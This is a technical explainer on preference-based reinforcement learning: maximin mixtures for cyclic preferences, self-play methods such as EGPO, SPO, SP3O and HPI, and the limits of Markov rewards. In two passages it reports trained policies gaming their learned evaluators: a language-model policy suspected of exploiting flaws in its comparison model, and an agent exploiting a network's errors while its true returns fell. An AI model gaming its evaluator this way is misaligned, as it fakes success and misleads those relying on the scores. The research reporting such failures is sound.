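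| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against a policy trained on the reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (pure self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (starting model only) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The policy trained only against the starting model was the worst at beating it. Munos and colleagues suspect this policy exploited flaws in the comparison model. The best blend beat pure self-play 59.2% of the time.

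The advantage over the reward-trained policy is less certain. It drops from 9.8 points to 1.9 when the weight changes from 0.125 to 0.25, then rises again, which suggests that chance differences between training runs matter a lot. Munos and colleagues say the experiment doesn't establish that either approach is better, since the approaches used different learned models and the researchers did not tune every method carefully.

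*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) speeds up convergence by taking a trial step before each real one. The method checks how options fare against the trial policy, then uses the results to update the original policy. This counteracts the circling because the policy responds to where play is heading. With exact feedback, the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor at each update. If the factor is 0.9, 44 updates remove 99% of the distance. Noise in the comparisons leaves some error but does not slow convergence.

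However, the guaranteed factor can be very close to 1 because the allowed step size falls as the number of possible responses grows. With 100 possible responses and a penalty weight of 0.01, the theorem guarantees a 99% reduction only after about 93,000 updates, and a language model has far more than 100 responses to choose from.

Zhou and colleagues also trained Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, with several methods for ten passes through the same prompts. EGPO's best version beat the reference policy 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD, and EGPO won 53–56% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD. These win rates were calculated with the same comparison model used to train the policies, so they show that EGPO optimises better for that comparison model, but not that people would prefer its responses.

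A follow-up by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, removes the penalty. After an initial period, the latest policy's distance to an equilibrium of the original game shrinks by a constant factor per update. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every option some probability. The three routes have one, but a game with even one plainly bad option does not, and most possible responses to a prompt are plainly bad.

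### Should an agent choose at random?

A manager may find it strange for a robot to choose its route by lottery. The lottery's guarantee also applies only before the draw. If the draw selects the corridor, 80% of comparisons still favour the courtyard.

When preferences form a cycle, any fixed choice always loses to some other option. If the robot must always take one route, the lift is the safest, because its worst defeat is 60 to 40. The mixture improves this worst case to 50 to 50. Whether that gain justifies choosing at random depends on the task. A language model that answers millions of prompts already samples its words at random, but a hospital might reasonably refuse to choose a patient's treatment that way.

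In practice, the mixtures may need little randomness. Dudík and colleagues computed more than a million of them for sets of search-ranking programs. Most contained only one or three programs, and none contained more than five.

Another objection to the maximin rule is that the robot has no opponent, so it is unclear why it should prepare for the worst one. Dudík and colleagues give an example with five options in which the fourth beats three of the other four and has the best average result. The maximin rule never chooses it, because an even mixture of the first three options beats it about 52% of the time. If the alternatives were a random sample of the options, the fourth would be the better choice. The maximin rule makes more sense when a critic can propose any alternative and ask people to compare it with what the agent does.

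### What if the available options change?

Under the maximin rule, the robot takes the lift more often than the corridor when the courtyard is open. If the courtyard closes, the robot always takes the corridor, because the corridor beats the lift. Removing one route therefore reverses which of the other two the robot takes more often.

When preferences among three routes form a cycle, any rule that follows the pairwise comparison whenever only two routes are open can make the robot abandon one route because another has closed. With all three open, the robot must give at least one route a positive share, and one of the other two routes is preferred to it. If the third route closes, the robot must stop using the less preferred route entirely.

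Under the maximin rule, adding an option that doesn't beat the current mixture leaves that mixture a valid solution, which protects it against duplicates. The Borda count lacks this protection. If the developers list the corridor twice, once for each side of the hallway, the Borda totals become −2 for each copy of the corridor, 0 for the lift and 4 for the courtyard, so the courtyard wins outright. If they list the lift twice instead, the lift wins. Under the maximin rule, the two copies divide the original route's share of the mixture. This is an advantage for language models, which can produce many versions of nearly the same response.

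### Can someone exploit the cycle?

A *money pump* is a series of trades that returns someone to where they started with less money. Suppose one manager has these cyclic preferences and has reserved the lift for the robot. The landlord offers three swaps, each for a small fee: the lift for the corridor, the corridor for the courtyard, and the courtyard for the lift. The manager accepts each swap because they prefer the new route to the one they give up. The robot ends up with the lift again, and the manager has paid three fees.

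If the margins measured what the manager would pay, the landlord could charge up to 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 for one trip round the cycle. Margins from a single score would sum to zero round the cycle, so the landlord could not profit this way.

Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that cycles could look like a serious barrier to automated decision making, but point out that an optimal mixture always exists. The agent therefore always has something to choose, but this doesn't prevent a money pump. An agent that applies the maximin rule to each offer separately compares only two options at a time, so it accepts every swap.

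The agent can protect itself by choosing between whole plans. Accepting all three swaps leaves it with the lift and three fees to pay, which is worse than keeping the lift. If fees always make a plan compare worse, the maximin rule never picks all three swaps, though it may pick a plan with one or two. The agent must then keep to its plan and refuse a swap it would accept if it considered that offer alone. An agent that optimises a quantile must do the same.

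Replacing the comparisons with a score stops the pump without requiring this discipline, but the agent then ignores some of the preferences it was meant to follow. It might always take the courtyard, for instance, even though 70% of comparisons favour the lift.

### When the cycle comes from a group

The money pump is weaker evidence of irrationality when the preferences belong to a group. In Condorcet's paradox, the group's preferences form a cycle even though no member's do, so no member would pay to go round it. The group could still lose money by voting on each swap separately, so it too should vote on whole plans. But no member has a mistaken belief or confused preference to correct, and a single score would only hide their disagreement.

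Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture reflects such disagreement better. Their example, adapted to the routes, has three groups of nearly equal size. One group prefers the corridor to the lift, another prefers the lift to the courtyard, and the third prefers the courtyard to the corridor. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. An agent trained on a fitted score always takes the corridor if the third group is slightly smaller than the others, and always takes the courtyard if it is slightly larger. In both cases, the maximin mixture gives each route a probability close to one third.

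Swamy and colleagues also argue that pooling two groups' comparisons can't overturn a choice that both groups support. If the same mixture is a maximin solution for each group separately, its average margin against every option is at least zero in both, so it is also a maximin solution for the pooled comparisons.

However, the maximin rule does not give each group a fair share. With two routes and a 51% majority for one, the robot always takes the majority's route, and the other 49% never get theirs. The mixture can also change abruptly. In the main example, as the corridor's lead over the lift shrinks towards zero, the lift's share rises from 50% towards 60%. Once the lift moves ahead, it beats both other routes, and its share jumps to 100%.

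## How are comparisons used in tasks with many steps?

A delivery robot makes thousands of decisions in a row, but comparing two whole runs shows only which run was better. If each run has 1,000 steps, the robot must assign credit to 2,000 actions from that one comparison.

SPO, a self-play method by Swamy and colleagues, rewards each run with its win rate against recent runs and divides that reward equally among the run's steps. If a run of 1,000 steps wins 70% of its comparisons, each step gets a reward of 0.0007. The step rewards add up to the run's win rate, so the best policy stays the same. But every action in a run gets the same credit, so the agent needs many runs to learn which actions helped.

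One advantage of comparing whole runs is that the comparison can depend on how a run unfolds. In one of Swamy and colleagues' tests, the agent had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its reward in the last quarter of the run below a limit. SPO consistently learned to earn more early and then hold back, but an agent trained on a reward model that scored each step separately often failed to do so.

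### Comparing less than a whole run

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) point out in *SP3O* that short segments give more information for the same amount of watching. Twenty pairs of 50-step segments contain as many steps as one pair of 1,000-step runs but give twenty answers instead of one.

A segment's worth depends on what comes after it as well as on the rewards within it. SP3O assumes that labellers add up the rewards within a segment, plus their own estimate of the reward the current policy will get afterwards. They would therefore prefer a segment in which the robot approaches its goal to one in which it moves away, even if its average distance from the goal is the same in both. Unlike the regret model, this model doesn't require labellers to know the best policy.

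SP3O turns the win rates into margins and uses them to update the policy without a reward model. To predict how a changed policy would perform, it reweights each old segment by how much likelier the new policy is to take the same actions. The probability ratios for each action are multiplied together, so a policy that makes every action in a 50-step segment 5% likelier gives that segment about 11 times its old weight. Long segments therefore make the estimates unstable, while short ones make them depend more on the labellers' guesses about the future. Assmus and colleagues prove an error bound that includes this tradeoff, and intermediate lengths also worked best in a small experiment. In simulated robotics and language-model tests, SP3O beat three other methods that don't use reward models in most settings, and its lead grew with the length of the task.

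The shortest comparison is between two actions in the same state. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy directly on such comparisons, using the same loss as CPL for single steps. The method matched or beat Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on six control tasks. But a program made the comparisons by checking which action had the higher estimated action value. It had learned those values from numerical rewards, so it had already solved the credit problem before it compared any actions.

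Gilbert and colleagues compare only the final states of runs. The reward for reaching a final state is the average margin by which it is preferred to the final states of the agent's past runs, and all other steps give zero reward. Finding the best policy for those rewards is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The agent repeats this process as it completes more runs, and its overall mix of outcomes approaches the maximin solution.

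Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, treat learning from comparisons as a game between two copies of a task. If the comparison depends only on the final states, each copy can use an existing algorithm for tasks whose rewards change from run to run. If it depends on the whole run, a policy may have to remember everything that has happened so far. Both methods assume that runs end by a known time.

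Wang and colleagues also prove that when a reward function explains comparisons of single state-action pairs, an agent can learn from them with no more experience than it would need with true rewards, and that the number of comparisons doesn't grow with that experience. Their method compares each new pair with one fixed pair and converts the win rate into a reward for an ordinary learning algorithm. It needs new comparisons only when the reward functions that still fit the data assign different rewards to the new pair. The method requires a known formula linking reward differences to win rates, such as Bradley-Terry.

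### Markov decision contests

Colaço Carr and colleagues define a *Markov decision contest* as a Markov decision process in which a margin M between state-action pairs replaces the reward. They allow margins that no reward function can match, as well as tasks that never end.

To compare two policies, they use occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure x(s,a) is the long-run average of the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a:

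x(s,a) = lim (1/T) Σ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summing over the first T steps as T grows.

Writing z for a state-action pair, the average margin of policy π over policy π' is

M̄(π,π') = Σ x(z) x'(z') M(z,z'),

where x and x' are the two occupancy measures. This is the average result of picking a random moment from each policy's behaviour and comparing the two. A policy is optimal if its average margin over every other policy is at least zero, which is the maximin rule applied to shares of time. If M is a difference of rewards, M̄ is the difference in average reward, and the optimal policies are the usual ones.

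Their main results require every policy to settle into one long-run pattern, whatever state the agent starts in. The delivery robot doesn't meet this requirement, because if it always waits, its battery stays at the level it started at. A simpler robot that can either deliver or rest on a charging mat, at either battery level, does meet it. After a delivery, its battery is low 80% of the time and full 20%. After a rest, these probabilities are reversed.

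Suppose the office's pooled preferences favour fast deliveries on a full battery over slow deliveries on a low battery, slow deliveries over resting, and resting over fast deliveries, which are noisy. Each preference has a margin of 1, and resting counts the same at both battery levels.

As in rock-paper-scissors, the optimal policy splits its time equally among the three options, which are fast deliveries on a full battery, deliveries on a low battery, and rest. The robot then delivers two thirds of the time and rests one third, so its battery is full for 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 40% of the time. To keep the split equal, it has to deliver on 5/6 of the occasions when its battery is full and 5/9 of the occasions when it is low.

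Unlike a one-off lottery between routes, the robot achieves these shares within a single long run.

### Why the policy needs no memory

A policy could use its whole history, for example by counting its visits to the full-battery state and resting on every sixth one. The average margin depends only on the occupancy measure, so a policy that rests in that state at random with probability 1/6 achieves the same average margin.

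Colaço Carr and colleagues show that this replacement always works under their condition on the task. For any policy with well-defined long-run shares, there is a *stationary* policy, which uses only the current state, with the same occupancy measure. In each state, it chooses each action with probability

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σ x(s,a'), summing over the actions a' in that state.

An optimal stationary policy therefore exists, and it is optimal even against opponents that use their whole history. Ordinary Markov decision processes have a similar result, but their best policy never needs to choose at random.

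### Solving a contest exactly

Treating every fixed policy as an option in a game quickly becomes impractical. With 20 states and three actions in each, there are about 3.5 billion policies that always take the same action in the same state. The paper avoids listing them by solving for the occupancy measure directly.

The shares must be nonnegative, sum to 1, and satisfy a balance condition. For every state s', the time spent there must equal the time spent entering it:

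Σ x(s',a') = Σ P(s'|s,a) x(s,a).

The left side sums over actions in s', the right side sums over all state-action pairs, and P gives the probabilities of moving between states. The remaining task is to find the largest guaranteed margin κ over all opponents. For this, the paper adds one number h(s) per state and requires, for every pair (s,a) an opponent might use,

Σ x(z) M(z,(s,a)) + Σ P(s'|s,a) h(s') − h(s) ≥ κ.

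The first term is the policy's average margin over that pair. If we average the inequality over any opponent's occupancy measure, the h terms cancel, because the opponent enters each state as often as it leaves it. The policy's average margin over this opponent is therefore at least κ, so one condition per state-action pair covers every possible opponent. By antisymmetry, the largest possible κ is 0.

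All these conditions are linear, so this is a *linear program*, a type of problem that computers can solve efficiently. With |S| states and |A| actions per state, the program has |S||A| + |S| + 1 variables and 2|S||A| + |S| + 1 constraints. For 20 states and three actions per state, that is 81 variables and 141 constraints. Solving a contest is therefore in the same broad complexity class as solving an ordinary Markov decision process, even though contests are more general.

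### A reward that changes with the policy

Large tasks have too many states for a linear program, so an agent has to learn from samples of its behaviour. For this, Colaço Carr and colleagues compare each state-action pair with the policy's own average behaviour. They call the result the *cumulant*:

c(s,a) = Σ x(s',a') M((s,a),(s',a')).

If M is a difference of rewards, the cumulant c(s,a) is the reward minus the policy's average reward. In general, the agent can use the cumulant like a reward, but the cumulant changes whenever the policy does. The long-run value of an action, Q_M(s,a), is the sum of the cumulants the agent expects after taking it. V_M(s) is the average of Q_M(s,a) over the policy's actions in state s. These sums need no discount factor, because the cumulants average zero over the policy's own behaviour. However, they require that policies don't alternate between states in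 a fixed rhythm forever.

Suppose the robot starts by choosing each action half the time. Its battery is then full half the time, and it spends a quarter of its time on each state-action pair. It rests half the time overall, so the cumulant of a fast delivery is ¼ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = −0.25.

| State and action | Cumulant | Q_M | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full, deliver | −0.25 | −0.175 | 47.5% |
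| Full, rest | 0 | −0.075 | 52.5% |
| Low, deliver | 0.25 | 0.325 | 59.9% |
| Low, rest | 0 | −0.075 | 40.1% |

To get from the cumulants to Q_M, we need the value of each state. On a full battery, the robot's expected cumulant is ½ × (−0.25) + ½ × 0 = −0.125. After that, it is equally likely to be at either battery level, so its expected cumulants are zero. This gives V_M(full) = −0.125 and, by the same calculation, V_M(low) = 0.125. Delivering leads to a low battery 80% of the time, so the expected value of the next state is 0.8 × 0.125 − 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.075. We add this to the cumulant for delivering and subtract the same amount from the cumulant for resting.

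*Hedged Policy Iteration* (HPI) then multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ_M) and rescales the probabilities in each state to sum to 1. The last column of the table uses a learning rate η of 1, larger than the theory recommends, to make the change visible.

On a full battery, this first update wrongly lowers the probability of delivering to 47.5%, while the optimal policy delivers 83% of the time. But the update also makes slow deliveries more common, so fast deliveries, which beat them, win more of their comparisons. In the second iteration, delivering on a full battery has a Q_M about 0.08 higher than resting, so the probability of delivering starts to rise.

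Like SPO, HPI can keep circling, so its guarantee is about an average. The algorithm averages the occupancy measures of all its policies and returns the stationary policy with that average. After K iterations with a suitable learning rate, no policy can beat the returned one by more than

4 M_max τ √(log|A| / K),

where M_max is the largest margin and τ measures how slowly policies settle into their long-run behaviour. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, but it can make τ larger. In the robot example, M_max is 1 and τ is 2.5, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 6,900 iterations. Halving the gap takes four times as many.

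### HPI on simulated robots

For larger tasks, Colaço Carr and colleagues estimate each cumulant by comparing a state-action pair with a sample of the agent's recent pairs. They use neural networks to represent the policy and estimate the values. They also tested HPI-Clip, a variant that borrows from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

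They compared both versions with SPO on 13 tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, training each method ten times per task. Eleven were standard tasks such as running and reaching, where the margin was the difference in the task's numerical reward. The other two had cyclic margins. In one, a walker had three modes: being tall was better than being fast, being fast was better than being stable, and being stable was better than being tall. The optimal policy spends a third of its time in each mode. In the other, the best policy moves the tip of a robot arm in a circle.

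The paper scores the methods by the area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final performance. It reports that HPI's 95% confidence interval exceeded or overlapped SPO's on 12 of the 13 tasks, and concludes that HPI is significantly more efficient. This is weak evidence, because the intervals can overlap when the methods are tied or even when SPO is slightly ahead. The appendix gives a more useful figure, the number of tasks on which one method's interval was entirely above the other's.

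| Tasks and margins | HPI better than SPO | HPI worse | HPI-Clip better than SPO | HPI-Clip worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 standard, exact margins | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 cyclic, exact margins | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 11 standard, learned margins | 8 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 cyclic, learned margins | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With exact margins, HPI was clearly better on 8 of the 13 tasks, and HPI-Clip on 9. The advantage persisted when the researchers replaced the exact margins with models trained on 100,000 comparisons per task. However, those comparisons came from the runs of agents that had already trained on the exact margins. An agent without those margins would not start with such a good sample of behaviour.

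The standard tasks mainly show the benefit of feedback at every step. SPO averages the comparison results over a run, while HPI keeps a separate result for each step. Averaging over more steps reduced performance in most environments. In the standard tasks, HPI-Clip is also essentially PPO, because the margins are reward differences. Only the two cyclic tasks test something that PPO with a fixed reward can't do.

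Comparing an agent with its recent behaviour can also remove the learning signal. On easy tasks, the methods' performance collapsed once recent policies were so good that a new one could hardly beat them. Colaço Carr and colleagues fixed this by also comparing new policies with 100 samples kept from the first, untrained policy.

### Comparing what happened next

HPI needs a margin between individual state-action pairs, and a labeller may not be able to judge a single moment. Yu instead compares everything that happened from a given moment onwards:

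1. Start eight runs from the same state and let them unfold independently.
2. At each time step, compare the remainders of every two runs that are still going. The better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, or both get 0 for a tie.
3. Average each run's results at that step. This average is the advantage of the action the run took there.
4. Update the policy with PPO, using these advantages, and repeat.

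If four runs are still going and will earn 9, 6, 6 and 2 from this point, their advantages are 1, 0, 0 and −1. The agent receives only the results of the comparisons, not the four numbers. Rewards earned before an action don't affect its advantage.

Two runs may be in different states at the same time step, so a good action taken with a low battery can lose to a poor one taken with a full battery. Yu corrects for this with a critic, a network that scores states and learns from the same comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the critic gives the run with the full battery a 75% chance of winning. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, that run's expected result is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Subtracting this from the actual result makes a win count as 0.5 and a loss as −1.5.

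The correction reduces noise without changing the average update, because it depends on the states and not on the actions taken there. The critic must therefore learn only from earlier batches, since training on the current comparisons would make its predictions depend on the actions being evaluated.

Yu proves that, on average, the method updates the policy as if each run's remaining reward were its win rate against the other runs still going at that time. The method also gives less weight to late steps that few runs reach. If the environment is deterministic and the policy doesn't randomise after the action, the method ranks actions by their true values. Otherwise, it can rank an action that wins more often above one with a higher average reward. In 300 small deterministic tasks with random policies, it reversed the true order of 2.1% of action pairs.

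### Results on six control tasks

Yu tested the method on six tasks, using a program to compare runs by their true rewards. The table shows the final returns on four of them, averaged over ten training runs, with 95% confidence intervals. Higher returns are better. All the methods in the table learned only from comparisons.

| Task | Per-step comparisons | With critic | Reward model and PPO | SPO |
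| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 1,481 ± 162 | 2,196 ± 523 | 2,371 ± 690 | 1,310 ± 363 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 1,881 ± 414 | 2,114 ± 171 | 1,827 ± 162 | 2,564 ± 688 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 262 ± 4 | 258 ± 12 | 205 ± 11 | 102 ± 47 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −128 ± 94 | −86 ± 3 | −208 ± 110 | −126 ± 94 |

The critic significantly improved the results on HalfCheetah, but not on Hopper. The reward model, which learned from the same comparisons, performed about as well as the per-step method overall but significantly worse on LunarLander. Its scores explained only 70% of the comparisons on LunarLander, but at least 99% on HalfCheetah and Hopper. A reward model is therefore a reasonable choice when step-by-step rewards fit the comparisons well.

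In a small grid world where the agent has to unlock a door, SPO and both per-step versions always succeeded by the end of training, but SPO's average return during training was 22% lower.

A separate test compared per-step credit with giving every action in a run the same result, with each method trained five times. On HalfCheetah, after two million steps, the return was 1,094 with per-step comparisons and −39 with whole-run comparisons. The two methods differed little on pole balancing, Acrobot and Hopper. The credit problem can therefore be severe, but it isn't in every long task.

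With numerical rewards, PPO scored 4,488 on HalfCheetah, about twice the score of the best version of Yu's method. The loss of magnitudes in comparisons doesn't seem to be the main reason for this gap. Yu ran a version of GRPO that gave credit at each step using numerical returns, and it scored only 1,622, not significantly more than the 1,481 from comparisons. PPO also has a critic that learned from numerical rewards, which may account for much of its lead. On LunarLander, the comparison method significantly beat PPO, 262 to 235, after longer training.

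A learned comparison model can't simply replace the observed comparisons. When Yu used a network's predictions as the advantages, the agent learned fastest for about 1.2 million steps on HalfCheetah, then got steadily worse. The policy had learned to exploit the network's errors about actions, even though the network's accuracy at comparing states stayed at about 67% throughout.

### Wrong labels and limited labels

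The effect of labelling errors depends on where they occur. On LunarLander, Yu made about 25% of the labels wrong in several ways:

| Errors | Without critic | With critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Random, on any comparison | 70 | 259 |
| Mostly on near-ties | 258 | 261 |
| Favouring the run listed first | 250 | 263 |

Random errors in a quarter of the labels halve the average update, because the wrong labels cancel an equal number of correct ones. The noise stays the same size. Errors on near-ties do less harm because the clear comparisons remain correct. Position bias averages out if the order of presentation doesn't depend on the actions. The critic protected the agent from random errors on LunarLander, but Yu found no significant benefit from it under near-tie errors or position bias.

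Comparing every pair of eight runs takes 28 comparisons per time step. On HalfCheetah, where a run lasts 1,000 steps, three million steps of training produce 375 groups of eight runs and require 10.5 million comparisons. Yu found that comparing all pairs only every tenth step, and applying the result to the next ten actions, preserved 99% of the final return without the critic but only 77% with it. Comparing each run with one random opponent at every step uses more labels, about 15% of the total, but preserved only 81% without the critic and 69% with it. A single opponent gives each action little more than a noisy yes or no, which is less useful than a ranking among eight runs.

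Even the reduced schedule takes about a million comparisons on HalfCheetah, far more than the 700 human comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used in their robotics tests. If a judge ranks all eight runs at once, the number falls to 37,500 rankings, but a program or a language model would still have to do them. The method also needs a simulator that can restart several runs from the same state.

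Yu tested language models as judges of written descriptions of LunarLander runs. Two Gemini models agreed with the true rewards on 64% and 66% of pairs when they ranked the descriptions, but on only 57% and 55% when they scored each one from 0 to 10, which left about half of the pairs tied. Some of the disagreement was reasonable, because craft that were standing still with their engines firing slightly did not receive the landing bonus.

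In a final pilot, the lander also had to finish on the left half of the pad, a requirement missing from the original reward. One of the Gemini models ranked the runs every 20 steps. In the first attempt, the agent crashed every time because the descriptions left out the lander's speed, so the model couldn't distinguish a near-landing from a violent impact. With better descriptions, 99% of the runs that didn't crash ended on the left, compared with 52% for PPO trained on the original reward.

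But only 27% of runs landed when the judge supplied the comparisons, compared with 92% when a program supplied correct ones. Early in training, almost every comparison was between two crashes, and the judge was right on only 53% of the nearly tied pairs. Errors on near-ties are harmless only if the agent also gets enough clear comparisons to learn from.

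## Which goals can rewards and comparisons express?

In 2004, Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. To test this *reward hypothesis*, we need a way to describe goals that doesn't already mention reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use three:

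- **A set of acceptable policies.** The reward has to make these policies equally good and all others worse.
- **An order over policies.** The order can separate great, good and terrible policies, and can leave some pairs unranked.
- **An order over trajectories of a fixed length.** An example is "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get to the subgoal within twenty".

One question is whether some *Markov reward* can express a given goal in a given environment. A Markov reward depends only on the current step.

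A reward can easily express the goal of following one particular deterministic policy. It is 1 whenever the agent takes the action that policy would take, and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, regard this case as trivial and judge a reward by how it orders all policies. An agent in a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

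### A goal that no reward captures

Suppose the delivery robot alternates forever between a morning and an afternoon shift, and takes either the corridor (C) or the lift (L) in each. To spread the noise, the office wants the two shifts to use different routes, in either order. If we write the morning's route first, CL and LC are acceptable, and CC and LL are not. This example adapts Abel and colleagues' main counterexample.

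Let m be the reward for a route in the morning and a the reward in the afternoon. If the robot starts in the morning, the returns are

- V(CL) = [m(C) + γa(L)]/(1 − γ²)
- V(LC) = [m(L) + γa(C)]/(1 − γ²)
- V(CC) = [m(C) + γa(C)]/(1 − γ²)
- V(LL) = [m(L) + γa(L)]/(1 − γ²).

Adding them in pairs gives

V(CL) + V(LC) = V(CC) + V(LL),

because each side contains all four rewards once. If CL and LC were both better than CC and LL, the left side would be larger. So no reward works.

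The same equation rules out an order over policies that puts CL and LC on top, and an order over trajectories that ranks single days in this way. Changing the discount factor or how one shift leads to another doesn't make either order possible. If CL and LC are both optimal, both routes are optimal in each shift, so every combination is optimal.

Abel and colleagues' proofs also contain a more general test. You must be able to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. This is because an agent can reach an optimal policy through single changes that never make things worse. Accepting only CL and LC fails the test because going from one to the other requires passing through CC or LL. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid fails too, because changing one square at a time produces policies that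 mix directions.

Sometimes it is enough for a reward to rank the rejected policies below the accepted ones. If the office rejects only LL, a reward of 1 for the corridor and 0 for the lift puts LL last. But no reward can make the other three policies equally good and LL worse, because if those three had the same value, the equation would give LL that value too.

A different failure occurs when policies differ only in states the robot never visits. If the original robot starts with a full battery and always waits, its battery never gets low. No reward can then favour "wait when full, recharge when low" over "wait when full, deliver when low", because the two policies earn the same return.

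Given a complete description of the environment and the goal, a linear program can find a suitable reward or show that none exists. Abel and colleagues used it to test 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random, the results don't show how often rewards fail to express goals that people actually have.

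### When a Markov reward is enough

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over gambles on whole histories, instead of preferences over policies. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, each history can be assigned a utility. A reward with memory can then always express the preferences, since the reward for a step can be how much it changes the utility of the history so far. The preferences must also satisfy a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, for a reward without memory to express them.

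Let t be a first step, and let A and B be two ways in which things could continue. The condition requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 that makes these two gambles equally good for every A and B:

- t then A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), or B with probability γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))
- t then B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), or A with probability γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)).

Suppose t is a one-minute wait, A is a delivery and B is a lost parcel. If γ(t) = 1, all the probabilities are ½. In one gamble, the robot either waits and then delivers, or loses the parcel at once. In the other, it either waits and then loses the parcel, or delivers at once. The manager has to be indifferent between delaying the delivery and delaying the loss.

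An impatient manager would prefer to delay the loss, which requires a lower γ(t). With γ(t) = ½, the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. If a delivery is worth 4, a loss 0 and the wait itself 0, then a delivery after a wait is worth 2. The gambles are worth 2/3 × 2 and 1/3 × 4, both equal to 4/3.

In terms of utilities, the condition is

u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

An earlier step can therefore shrink the gap between two continuations, but can't reverse it. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, and r(t) is the utility of t alone, the formula becomes

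u(t, A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

This is the usual rule for computing a return, except that the discount can depend on the step. A discount of 0, for example, ends the task. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences over histories have a Markov reward of this kind if and only if they meet all five conditions. They also formalised the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

The office's wish for different routes breaks the fifth condition. After a morning on the corridor route, the lift is the better continuation, so it must have a higher utility than the corridor. After a morning on the lift route, the corridor is better, so it must have the higher utility, which contradicts the first requirement.

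Bowling and colleagues deal with the unvisited state differently, by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on the histories those policies produce. Two policies that produce the same histories are then equally good by definition, so preferring one to the other isn't a goal in their sense.

A larger state solves the problem of the two shifts. If the afternoon state records the morning's route, a reward of 1 for switching routes makes exactly the right behaviour optimal. The designer can do this even if the agent doesn't track the extra information. But recording the last ten choices between two routes multiplies the number of states by up to 1,024.

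### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Suppose a fast route damages 2% of parcels and a slow one damages none. The manager wants deliveries to be as fast as possible, with at most 1% of parcels damaged on average, so the robot should take the fast route half the time. A reward for speed minus a penalty for damage gives each route a fixed average score, and the robot always takes the route with the higher score. If the scores are equal, every split between the routes is optimal, including always taking the fast route and damaging 2% of parcels.

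Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a rule for combining several rewards only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes lexicographic priorities, maximising the lowest of several rewards, counting how many targets a policy meets, and limits like the manager's.

The damage limit also breaks the independence condition. The manager prefers always taking the slow route to always taking the fast one, because the fast route exceeds the limit. But if we mix each policy half and half with the slow route, the preference reverses, because the mixture containing the fast route damages only 1% and is quicker.

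**Risk.** A cautious manager might value the square root of the total reward, so each further unit adds less value. Suppose the robot can take a certain reward of 4, or flip a coin for 9 or nothing. If it has earned nothing so far, the certain reward is better (a utility of 2, against an average of 1.5 for the coin flip). If it has already earned 100, the coin flip is slightly better (10.22 against 10.20). A Markov reward can't make the choice depend on past earnings.

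Skalse and Abate's theorem on risk covers all conceivable runs and discount factors of at least ½. If two Markov rewards rank every run in the same order, their returns differ only by a scale factor and a constant. No Markov reward can therefore produce the square root or logarithm of another Markov reward's return. Some environments are exceptions. If no two paths lead to the same state, each state identifies everything that came before it, so any transformation of the return is possible.

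A larger state doesn't solve every problem with risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that randomly receives 0 or 1 and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the manager dislikes variance enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. If the state includes the earlier reward, a Markov reward can make this policy optimal. But it can't reproduce the manager's full ranking, because a penalty on variance also violates independence. If the penalty is 4 times the variance, a certain 1 scores higher than a certain 0. Mixing each equally with a certain 0 gives scores of 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5 and 0, so the order reverses.

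**Possibility.** Skalse and Abate also study *modal* goals, such as "always be able to return to the start", which depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. In a known building, the designer can list the rooms whose doors lock behind the robot and penalise entering them. But if the locks change, the list is wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal goal in a given environment, but that no single reward can express it in all environments unless the goal doesn't depend on the environment.

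### Several rewards with thresholds

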